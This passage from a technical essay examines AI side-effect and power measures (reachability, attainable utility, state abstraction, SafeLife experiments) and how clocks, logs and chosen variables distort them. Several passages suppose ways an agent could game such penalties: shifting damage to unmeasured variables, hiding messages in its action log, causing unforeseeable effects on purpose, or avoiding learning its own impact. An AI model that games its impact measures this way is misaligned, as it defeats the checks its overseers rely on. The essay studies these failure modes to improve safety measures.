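with the sum running over the possible goals. An exponent ζ above 1 favours reliable control over many uncertain chances, and they suggest 2. For a person in the two-room world who always acts perfectly, with the three places as goals and γ = 0.9, the score is log₂(1 + 0.81 + 0.81) ≈ 1.39 bits in a room and 0 bits in off. Adding an idle clock or log to the state changes neither figure.

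Heitzig and Potham's earlier measure, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), could not have used clock-free goals. It counted a reward of 1 whenever the person entered a goal state, and they wanted the total to be a probability. They therefore required that a person in one state of a goal could never reach another state of the same goal, for example because all of them had the same timestamp. The goal "in the store at any time" breaks this rule, and a person who goes there and stays collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 10 at γ = 0.9. The 2026 formula avoids this because it stops at the first arrival.

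In a small experiment in the 2025 paper, a locked door separated a person from part of a grid. The robot treated every open cell as a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, with no information about which cell the person wanted to reach. The experiment shows that a measure based on places can lead to helpful behaviour, but one small grid is little evidence about harder settings.

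The choice of goals can also reverse a ranking. In an example from *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, a robot that maximised a person's empowerment would give them seven irrelevant switches and block all four of their goals. If we count only the four goals, the person's capability for each is 0 with the switches and 1 with the alternative, so the alternative ranks higher. The paper justifies ignoring everything else on the grounds that people care whether a room is clean, not where each dust particle is.

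A modeller can also keep the record in some targets and drop it from others. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* shows that the recursion for C works unchanged for goals about the route, once the states record the history. For example, the target "in the hall at any time" uses neither the clock nor the log, "in the hall by step 6" uses only the clock, and "in the hall after visiting the store" uses only the log.

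### What an ignored variable can hide

If a target doesn't include the time, early and late arrival count the same unless there is discounting. Suppose a robot locks a person in the hall for 100 steps and then opens the door. Without discounting, this doesn't count as a loss, because the person can still reach the store eventually. At γ = 0.99, the store's reachability falls from 0.99 to about 0.36, and at γ = 0.9 it falls almost to 0, as if the robot had locked the door for good. Heitzig and Potham build this kind of loss into their axioms by requiring a person's capability to attain a goal to be below 1 until they attain it, because a goal can stop mattering in the meantime.

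A discount factor only roughly captures how much a delay matters. If a patient needs medicine by step 8, delivery at step 7 is in time and delivery at step 9 is too late, but at γ = 0.9 their discounted values are 0.48 and 0.39. If the model includes the patient's health, the target can be "patient healthy", because the transitions already account for the effect of late delivery. Otherwise the target has to include the deadline. Krakovna and colleagues point out that discounted reachability also ignores harms other than delay on the way to a state. A state one step away counts as almost fully reachable even if that step carries a large negative reward.

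A log can affect what is reachable if somebody acts on it. Suppose a guard reads the robot's log and permanently locks the store if the log records a forced entry. From the hall, the store's reachability is γ if the log is clean and 0 if it isn't. Deleting the log from the model would hide this difference, just as deleting the clock hid the locking door. Keeping the log in the starting state is enough to preserve the difference.

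In Heitzig and Potham's model, the robot can bind itself to a policy, for instance by promising to respond to commands in certain ways, and different histories of commitments count as different states. The goals, however, don't distinguish between worlds where the robot has made a commitment and worlds where it hasn't. The record of commitments still helps people attain their goals, because they use what they know of it to decide what to do. Under these assumptions, and with one perfectly rational person, Heitzig and Potham prove that a fully optimising robot does at least as well by committing itself in advance to what it would have done anyway.

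Other records are worth protecting for what they contain. If a hospital robot wipes the list of doses a patient has received, it can still reach every room as easily as before, so a measure with only rooms as targets does not change. A measure does reflect the damage if the list itself is a target, or if the patient's health is a target and the model includes nurses who rely on the list.

An agent that is penalized only for changes to some variables also has a reason to shift damage to the others. In the example with two vases, suppose the targets include only the condition of the first. There are then two projected states, one with the first vase intact and one with it broken. Breaking the first vase makes one of them unreachable, for a penalty of 1/2. There is no penalty for breaking the second vase, or a hundred more that the targets leave out, so an agent that had to break either the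 first vase or those hundred would break the hundred. A step counter is one of the safest variables to leave out, because it goes up by one whatever the agent does. An action log is riskier, since the agent decides what goes into it and could leave messages there.

### Limiting what the agent perceives

Choosing the variables by hand is laborious, and Krakovna has considered a more automatic filter, the limits of the agent's perception. She worried that measures of side effects would respond mostly to things people don't care about, such as heat dissipation and the positions of air molecules. If the agent can't perceive air molecules, states that differ only in their positions look the same to it, as they do to a person. Her counterexample is poisonous gas, which matters to people but can be difficult to perceive. She concluded that it might be unwise to limit an agent's perception to the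 human level.

Distinguishing starting states from targets partly solves this problem. An agent that can't perceive a gas leak can't predict that someone will die of it, whatever the targets are. If it can perceive the leak, the measure doesn't have to count the gas separately, as long as "person alive" is among the targets. So it is better to filter what the measure counts than what the agent perceives.

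Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans reach a similar conclusion about foresight in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. An agent that foresees every small consequence of its actions may expect them all to be penalized so heavily that it does nothing. But they reject limiting the agent's ability to predict, because it needs that ability to avoid side effects.

They are more sympathetic to describing states coarsely. For instance, an agent that forecasts demand for an online shop can use broad totals without modeling each customer. But they see two limits. In a chaotic world, a small action can eventually change something as coarse as the weather, so the change shows up at any level of detail. And an advanced agent might change its own features to predict better, and the designer would then lose control over how coarse they are. The second problem is less serious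 if the designer fixes the targets separately from the features the agent uses for prediction, although somebody still has to connect the two.

### Who chooses the variables?

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues proposed a method for avoiding side effects that, according to Krakovna and colleagues, represents each state as a set of features, some of which the agent may change. If the agent might need to change others, the method selects questions for a human supervisor. Lindner and colleagues add that it selects the most informative ones. A clock would be easy to handle, since one answer from the supervisor could permit it to change at every step. Shah and colleagues instead try to infer what people care about from the starting state, assuming that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves.

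Krakovna and colleagues find both approaches promising but not yet general, because they rely on features of the state, and a supervisor can't protect something that no feature represents. The researchers also expect the second method to interfere with changes that would happen anyway, like other penalties that use the starting state as a baseline. Krakovna has said elsewhere that filtering out irrelevant factors automatically seems difficult, and that it may be impossible to design a useful measure that contains nothing about human values. She didn't consider this a fatal problem, as long as designing the measure is easier than teaching a machine human values in general.

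Choosing targets by hand can also distort a measure. If a designer lists each of ten shelves in the store as a separate goal but the yard as only one, locking the store will look about ten times as bad as locking the yard. Heitzig and Potham recognise this danger and the risk that someone could manipulate the list. As an alternative, they consider making every state a goal, which they find particularly convenient when the state graph is a tree.

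An action log turns the graph into such a tree, so this alternative would bring back the original problem. In the two-room world with a growing log, 10 steps left, γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, a person who acts perfectly would score exactly the same in a room as in off, about 13.6 bits.

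## Grouping states that count as the same

Dropping a variable is a crude way to make two states count as the same. Suppose a robot swaps two identical chairs. The swap doesn't matter, but the designer can't drop either chair's position, because people would care if that chair ended up in the garden. More generally, the designer can group states into equivalence classes, or define a distance between them, and give the agent credit for reaching any state in the target's class or close enough to the target. Dropping the log is the special case in which each class contains every augmented state with the same base state.

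### Credit for coming close

Krakovna and colleagues define a version of reachability for worlds so large that the agent may never reach a particular state but can reach a similar one. If δ(x, y) is the distance between two states, the similarity-based reachability of y from x is

R_δ(x; y) = max over policies of Σ (1 − γ) · γ^k · E[e^(−δ(Sₖ, y))],

where Sₖ is the state after k steps and the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step the agent earns between 0 and 1, depending on how similar its state is to the target. The undiscounted version is the highest similarity the agent can sustain in the long run:

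max over policies of lim E[e^(−δ(Sₖ, y))] as k → ∞.

The strictest distance is 0 between a state and itself and infinite between any two different states. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, with this distance, both versions equal ordinary reachability. In their proof, an agent that arrives at step N earns 1 at that step and every later one, which adds up to (1 − γ)(γ^N + γ^(N+1) + …) = γ^N. This assumes that the agent can stay in the target. An agent that has to shuttle between two cells can't stay in either, even without a clock. At γ = 0.9, its score for the cell it is already in is 1/(1 + γ) ≈ 0.53, while the ordinary reachability of that cell is 1.

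A timestamped target lasts for a single step, so no agent can stay in one. The agent earns credit once, and its score is ordinary reachability multiplied by 1 − γ. Without discounting, if the clock never stops, the score is 0 for every target, because in the long run the agent leaves them all behind. The unreachability penalty is then 1 even for an agent that is at the baseline. (If the clock stops and the last state repeats forever, the targets at the last step keep their scores and all earlier ones get 0.)

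To fix this, we can ignore time and define the distance between (s, t) and (s′, t′) as 0 if s = s′ and infinite otherwise. An agent that goes to room 1 and waits there now earns 1 at every step after it arrives. The table gives scores at γ = 0.9. In the third column, the target's timestamp is the earliest time the agent could be there.

| Start and target | Base model | Exact match, with timestamp | Distance that ignores time |
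|---|---|---|---|
| Room 2 to room 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Room 2 to room 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Off to room 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A distance that gives time only a small weight can still distort the score. If each step of difference between the clocks adds c to the distance, the score for going from room 2 to room 1 is (1 − γ)γ/(1 − γe^(−c)). At γ = 0.9, this is 0.83 for c = 0.01, 0.48 for c = 0.1 and 0.13 for c = 1. At γ = 0.99, even c = 0.01 cuts the score from 0.99 to 0.50. Without discounting, any positive c reduces the score to 0, because the gap between the clocks grows without limit.

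Relative reachability needs a further change, because it averages over all states in the model. The two-room world with an action log and up to 10 steps from room 1 has 88,573 logged states, and the agent is in a room in only 2,047 of them. With an undiscounted distance that ignores the log, an agent that switches off at the start loses access to exactly those 2,047. Its penalty is therefore 2,047/88,573, or about 0.02, compared with 2/3 in the base model. The penalty is this small because the average still counts each copy of "off" separately. To recover 2/3, the modeller has to average over classes, counting each once.

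Tolerances raise another difficulty. If two buckets of water belong to the same class whenever their salt content differs by less than 0.1 percentage points, a chain of small differences puts fresh water and brine in the same class. Fixed bands prevent this but separate nearly identical buckets on either side of a boundary. The exponential in Krakovna and colleagues' formula avoids both problems by giving partial credit, though someone still has to choose δ.

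### Classes from rewards and dynamics

Research on planning has produced several rules for grouping states automatically, mostly to make large problems easier to solve. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise five rules that they set out in 2006. The strictest preserves the one-step model. Its standard form, called bisimulation, groups two states together if every action gives the same reward in both and the same probability of moving into each group. The other four preserve the values of actions under every policy, the optimal values of all actions, the best action and its value, or only the best action. An optimal policy found using any of the first four rules is also optimal in the original model, but one found using the fifth may not be.

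Walsh and colleagues applied three of the rules to a grid world with two extra variables, Counter and Color. One action raises Counter by 1 and always costs 1. Another raises Color by 1 and costs more the higher Color already is. Both variables return to 0 after reaching a limit. Counter is a crude record of how often the agent has chosen one action, and nothing depends on it. All three rules dropped Counter. Only the rule that preserves the optimal values of all actions kept Color, because the value of raising Color depends on its current level, even though raising it is never sensible. The rule that preserves only the best action kept nothing but the agent's horizontal position, which led to suboptimal plans.

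All five rules can merge states that differ only in an unread action log, because the log affects neither rewards nor transitions. If the reward depends on the log, some of the merged states separate again. Suppose the agent in the two-room world earns a bonus at step 10 if the third entry in its log is "go to room 2". Until the third entry, the first four rules have to separate states at different time steps. From then until the bonus, they also have to separate logs whose third entries differ. They can still ignore all the other entries, and after step 10 they can ignore the whole log. If each complete log instead has its own random reward, as in the calculations of POWER, bisimulation merges almost nothing.

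These rules can also merge states that a measure of power should separate. If the reward is 0 everywhere, bisimulation puts both rooms and the off state in a single class. If only room 2 has a reward, "go to room 2" is the best action in either room. It is also tied for best in the off state, because no action does anything there. A rule that preserves only the best action can then put an agent that is on in the same class as one that is off. A robot's reward for carrying boxes doesn't depend on whether a vase is intact, so bisimulation may merge "vase intact" with "vase broken". To separate them, the designer would have to include the vase in the reward function, but side-effect penalties are meant for designers who haven't thought of it.

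Hutter starts from histories, which never recur, and looks for ways to reduce them to states. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009) considers maps from histories to states that keep enough information to predict the relevant future. It judges a map by how well an MDP can model the resulting sequence of states, actions and rewards. A map that kept a whole unread log would do badly, because no state would occur twice, leaving no data for estimating transition probabilities. Rewards always count as relevant, though, so if they depend on the log, the map must keep the part that predicts them.

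A later method in this line, extreme state aggregation, doesn't require the reduced states to form an MDP. According to *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (2020), it is the only known method with a single provable limit on the number of states needed for any problem. Rounding makes such a limit possible. At γ = 0.9, with rewards between 0 and 1, optimal values lie between 0 and 10. If we sort the value of each of three actions into bands of width 1, there are at most 10³ = 1,000 classes, however long the log grows. A reward that depends on the log can't raise this limit, but it can change which histories fall into the same class. Each class then contains situations that are worth about the same to one agent, even if they differ in other ways.

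Rounding also helps when a log matters only slightly. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) study approximate grouping in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* because exact grouping is no use when no two situations are exactly alike. If each log adds a different random bonus of up to 0.001 per step, exact grouping by value separates almost all the logged states. At γ = 0.9 the bonuses can't change any value by more than 0.01, so a tolerance of that size would merge the states again.

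### Averages over time

Randomness can make nearly every state unique, even without a clock or a log. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent earns points for building some patterns or removing others. Green patterns have no effect on its score, but a careless agent tends to destroy them. Some levels contain spawners, which create new living cells at random. Wainwright and Eckersley note that reachability measures have particular difficulty in these levels, because nearly every state the agent visits is unique.

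They therefore score side effects by comparing averages. After the agent's last step, they let the world run for 1,000 more steps and record how often each location contains each type of cell. They do the same for a copy of the world in which the agent never acted, starting at the same time. The score is the earth-mover distance between the two averages, which is the smallest total change needed to turn one into the other. Moving a cell one square counts as about 0.20, moving it five squares as 0.76, and adding or removing a cell as 1.

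For example, a row of three live cells in the Game of Life flips to a column and back until something disturbs it. If an agent delays the pattern by one step, the two worlds differ in four cells at every moment, but their averages are identical because each of those cells is alive half the time in both. The averages for random regions are similar but not identical. With 1,000 samples, two runs without an agent differ by about 10 per cent of the average number of randomly changing cells, and the difference shrinks with the square root of the number of samples.

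A timestamp doesn't affect this comparison, even if it is visible on the board, because both copies run for the same number of steps. An action log has no effect unless it is on the board, in which case the cells recording the agent's past actions would keep the two averages permanently different. Rewards aren't part of the calculation, so it doesn't matter whether the reward depends on the log.

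Wainwright and Eckersley intend the score only for testing, since an agent trained to minimise it would be learning the test. The score also penalises moving a crate equally whether or not the agent could push it back, so it doesn't measure reachability. But the earth-mover distance could serve as δ in Krakovna and colleagues' formula, which would then measure how closely the agent could restore the long-run averages.

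### Learned encodings

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested a learned description of the state in SafeLife. They had the agent move at random for 100,000 steps, then trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each observation and tries to reconstruct it, to reduce the agent's view of the board to a single number. That number became the reward for one auxiliary goal. Over the next million steps, the agent learned how much of this reward it could obtain after each action. For the rest of training, it received an attainable utility penalty whenever its action changed that amount, compared with doing nothing.

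The method worked better than one might expect, given how little its goal meant. The table compares it with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |

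An untrained random projection of the observation cut side effects by 48 per cent in the task with spawners but did little in the other tasks. Four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than one, which surprised Turner and colleagues, who couldn't explain it. Performance also seemed sensitive to which levels the agent trained on.

They offer a partial theoretical reason why such penalties should be small for reversible changes. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other with certainty in at most k steps, then the states' optimal values differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) for any reward function with values between 0 and 1. At the discount factor of 0.97 used in the experiments, this bound is 1 for a change the agent can undo in one step, and it approaches about 33 as k grows. The result doesn't apply directly when the state includes a timestamp, because no two different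 states can then be reached from each other. The bound still holds for lifted rewards, because their optimal values are the same as in the base model.

An encoder merges states that differ only in an unread log if the agent can't see the log. If the log is visible, the result depends on how much of the image it takes up. An autoencoder that compresses each image to a single number does best by keeping whatever varies most, which could easily be a long log or a bright clock. The task reward isn't used to train the encoder, so it doesn't affect which states are grouped together.

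| Basis for grouping | Merges states that differ only in an unread log? | Effect of a reward that depends on the log |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and dynamics | Yes | Separates states where the log affects a later reward |
| Optimal values | Yes | Separates states whose values differ |
| Best action only | Yes | Separates states only where the log changes the best action |
| Time averages | If the log isn't on the board | None |
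| Learned encoding | If the log is out of view or the encoder discards it | None |

### A bucket of water

Armstrong used an example about a bucket of water to argue that every such method needs human preferences. A robot has to get somewhere, and the fastest way is through a shallow pool. A bucket of water with a slightly different balance of salts stands at the edge of the pool, and the robot would kick it in on its way. The question is whether the robot can undo this.

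If only the quantity of water matters, the robot can refill the bucket by dipping it in the pool. If the exact salt balance matters, restoring it would take a lot of work. If the individual molecules matter, the robot can never get them all back. Suppose refilling the bucket takes 3 steps and restoring the salts takes 60. At γ = 0.99, the reachability of the original bucket is 0.97, 0.55 or 0, depending on which states count as the same bucket.

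In Armstrong's example, whether a robot can acceptably disturb a bucket of water depends on why the water matters to people, if it does. It might be ordinary water, water whose salts somebody has balanced for an industrial process, or water from the last bath of somebody's beloved husband before he died. The robot and the water behave the same way in all three cases. Always walking round the bucket wouldn't solve the problem, because almost everything the robot does is irreversible by some standard, and a robot that avoided every such action would do nothing. Armstrong concluded that a measure of irreversibility has to include some human preferences, but not all of them, since people with very different values can agree about what counts as a small impact.

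In physics, Wallace (2023) makes irreversibility relative in a related way. *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility* treats thermodynamics as a theory of what an agent can make a physical system do. It represents the limits of the agent's control with a coarse-graining, which ignores fine detail. The principle that entropy never decreases then holds relative to a coarse-graining, and an agent with finer control can violate it. Other limits are absolute, since even an agent with complete microscopic control can't turn heat into work in a process that returns the system to its initial state. But Wallace's coarse-grainings describe what an agent can do, whereas Armstrong's cases differ in what people want. A robot that could sort individual ions could restore the salts more easily, but it still wouldn't know whether anybody needed them restored.

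One commenter tried to define the classes from physics alone, using features that remain informative as time passes. The amount of energy in a system is such a feature, whereas a hash of its atoms' positions is not. If the wrong salt balance would make a nuclear reactor explode, the two buckets lead to very different futures, and the robot should leave the bucket alone. If somebody is about to tip the bucket into the pool anyway, the futures are much the same. This approach works well for the industrial bucket because it separates states with different consequences, but it doesn't work for the bath water. If nobody can tell that the robot has replaced the water, no later event depends on the difference, yet the widow would object if she knew.

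Another commenter suggested inferring the relevant features from human behaviour. People seem to pursue fairly simple functions of certain high-level features, so the measure could penalise irreversible changes to those. Some of the evidence could come from Shah and colleagues' method of inferring preferences from the starting state, which Krakovna described as learning an impact measure with no human input. A third commenter observed that people already draw conclusions from how they find things, because nobody would normally leave something precious unattended in a cheap-looking container and in other people's way. This inference is reasonable, but it would be wrong if, for example, a widow had only just put down a bucket that was precious to her.

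### Options in a chaotic world

Small causes can have large effects, as in Krakovna's example that taking a different route to work may change which people are born. Every action, including doing nothing, then leads to a different branch of the future, and no two branches share an exact state. Exact reachability has the same problem when the state includes a full history.

Krakovna thought that an agent in such a world could still preserve its options even though it could never return to an earlier state. Suppose one of the goals in an attainable utility measure rewards the presence of vases. Breaking a vase makes that goal harder to achieve, even though the air molecules are arranged differently in each branch whether or not the vase is there. The class "a vase is present" contains states from every branch, so the agent can reach it from any branch where it has a vase or can make one. She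 expected chaos to cause no further trouble once somebody had found a set of goals that irrelevant details didn't dominate, but that is a demanding condition.

Krakovna was less confident about effects that matter to people but are hard to predict. People generally hold each other responsible only for effects that are easy to foresee. She worried that if a penalty worked the same way, an agent might cause unpredictable effects on purpose. She thought the easiest solution was to limit the agent's ability to model its effects, though this would clearly make the agent less useful. The commenter who proposed informative features had a partial answer. If a robot has no idea how its movements affect the weather, it is as likely to prevent a hurricane as to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out in its calculations. Once it works out how to cause a hurricane by twitching its elbow, they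 no longer cancel, and the penalty applies. The penalty would still miss a robot that avoids finding out what its actions will do.

### Do goals over observations avoid the choice?

Turner thought an event has a large impact on people if it changes how well they can get what they want, regardless of how much it changes the world, so he considered arguments about molecules irrelevant. Someone who receives a $20,000 bonus would welcome it just as much after learning that money is made of particles. Measuring attainable utility doesn't require a distance between states or a list of objects. When the agent can't fully see its environment, its goals are functions of what it senses, so air molecules that no sensor detects play no role. Turner also expected measurements based on many different goals to agree about large changes, because nearly all goals become harder to achieve when an agent loses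 its power to act.

A set of goals always divides states into classes. Two states belong to the same class if every goal in the set has the same optimal value in both, and the attainable utility penalty for moving between them is then zero. Turner once discussed using a single goal, the agent's own survival. In the two-room world, this goal puts both rooms in one class and the off state in another, whatever the log contains. This grouping is sensible, and it results from Turner's choice of goal.

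Defining goals over observations doesn't always remove the effect of records either. If a goal assigns a reward to each observation and the sensor shows only the current room, the log has no effect. But Turner also described impact in terms of the agent's ability to produce favourable histories of actions and observations. If each history gets its own random value, the goals depend on the action log even though no sensor detects it. In a deterministic world, every departure from the default action then incurs the same expected penalty, as it does when the state includes a growing log.

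In the bucket example, the measured loss of power depends heavily on which results the sensor can distinguish. Suppose the agent can keep the original water, kick the bucket over and leave it empty, or refill it from the pool, and that γ is close to 1. Each distinguishable result has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, so the best of k results has an average reward of k/(k + 1), as with POWER. Permanently losing one of the k results then lowers the average reward by 1/(k(k + 1)) per step.

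| What the sensor detects | Results before the spill | Results after | Average loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full or empty | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Salt balance | 3 | 2 | 0.083 |
| Molecules, with 1,000 possible refills | 1,002 | 1,001 | 0.000001 |

With exact reachability, a finer description makes the spill irreversible. With random goals over observations, a sensor for individual molecules means that the spill barely lowers measured power, because the original water is only one of about a thousand fillings that a goal might favour. The measure therefore gives the widow's water almost no protection, even with the only sensor that could identify it. To protect that water, someone has to include the goal of keeping it and give that goal enough weight.

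One of Armstrong's readers defended the measure on different grounds, suggesting that for most goals a refilled bucket with the same salts is as good as the original, so the penalty is roughly the cost of restoring the mixture. An expensive mixture would then get more protection than a cheap one without any information about human preferences. This may well hold for the goals that people and useful machines tend to have, but it fails for independent random rewards over molecules, so it depends on a view about which goals are typical. Another reader noted that if a system doesn't track salt, its goals can't depend on salt, and that deciding what to track is already a partial choice of preferences. Armstrong agreed and said that this was his argument.

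Turner could accept all this and reply that he wanted to stop an agent from taking power away from people, not to protect particular buckets. For that purpose, the exact choice of goals may matter much less, provided they don't depend on an idle log. The SafeLife results give some support, since using one learned goal with no obvious connection to green patterns often protected them. But those patterns were near the agent, and its own actions threatened them. Turner and colleagues warned that an agent's effects on distant parts of the world might not show up in its auxiliary values. They also hadn't yet evaluated the method in partly observable environments, where goals over observations differ from goals over states.
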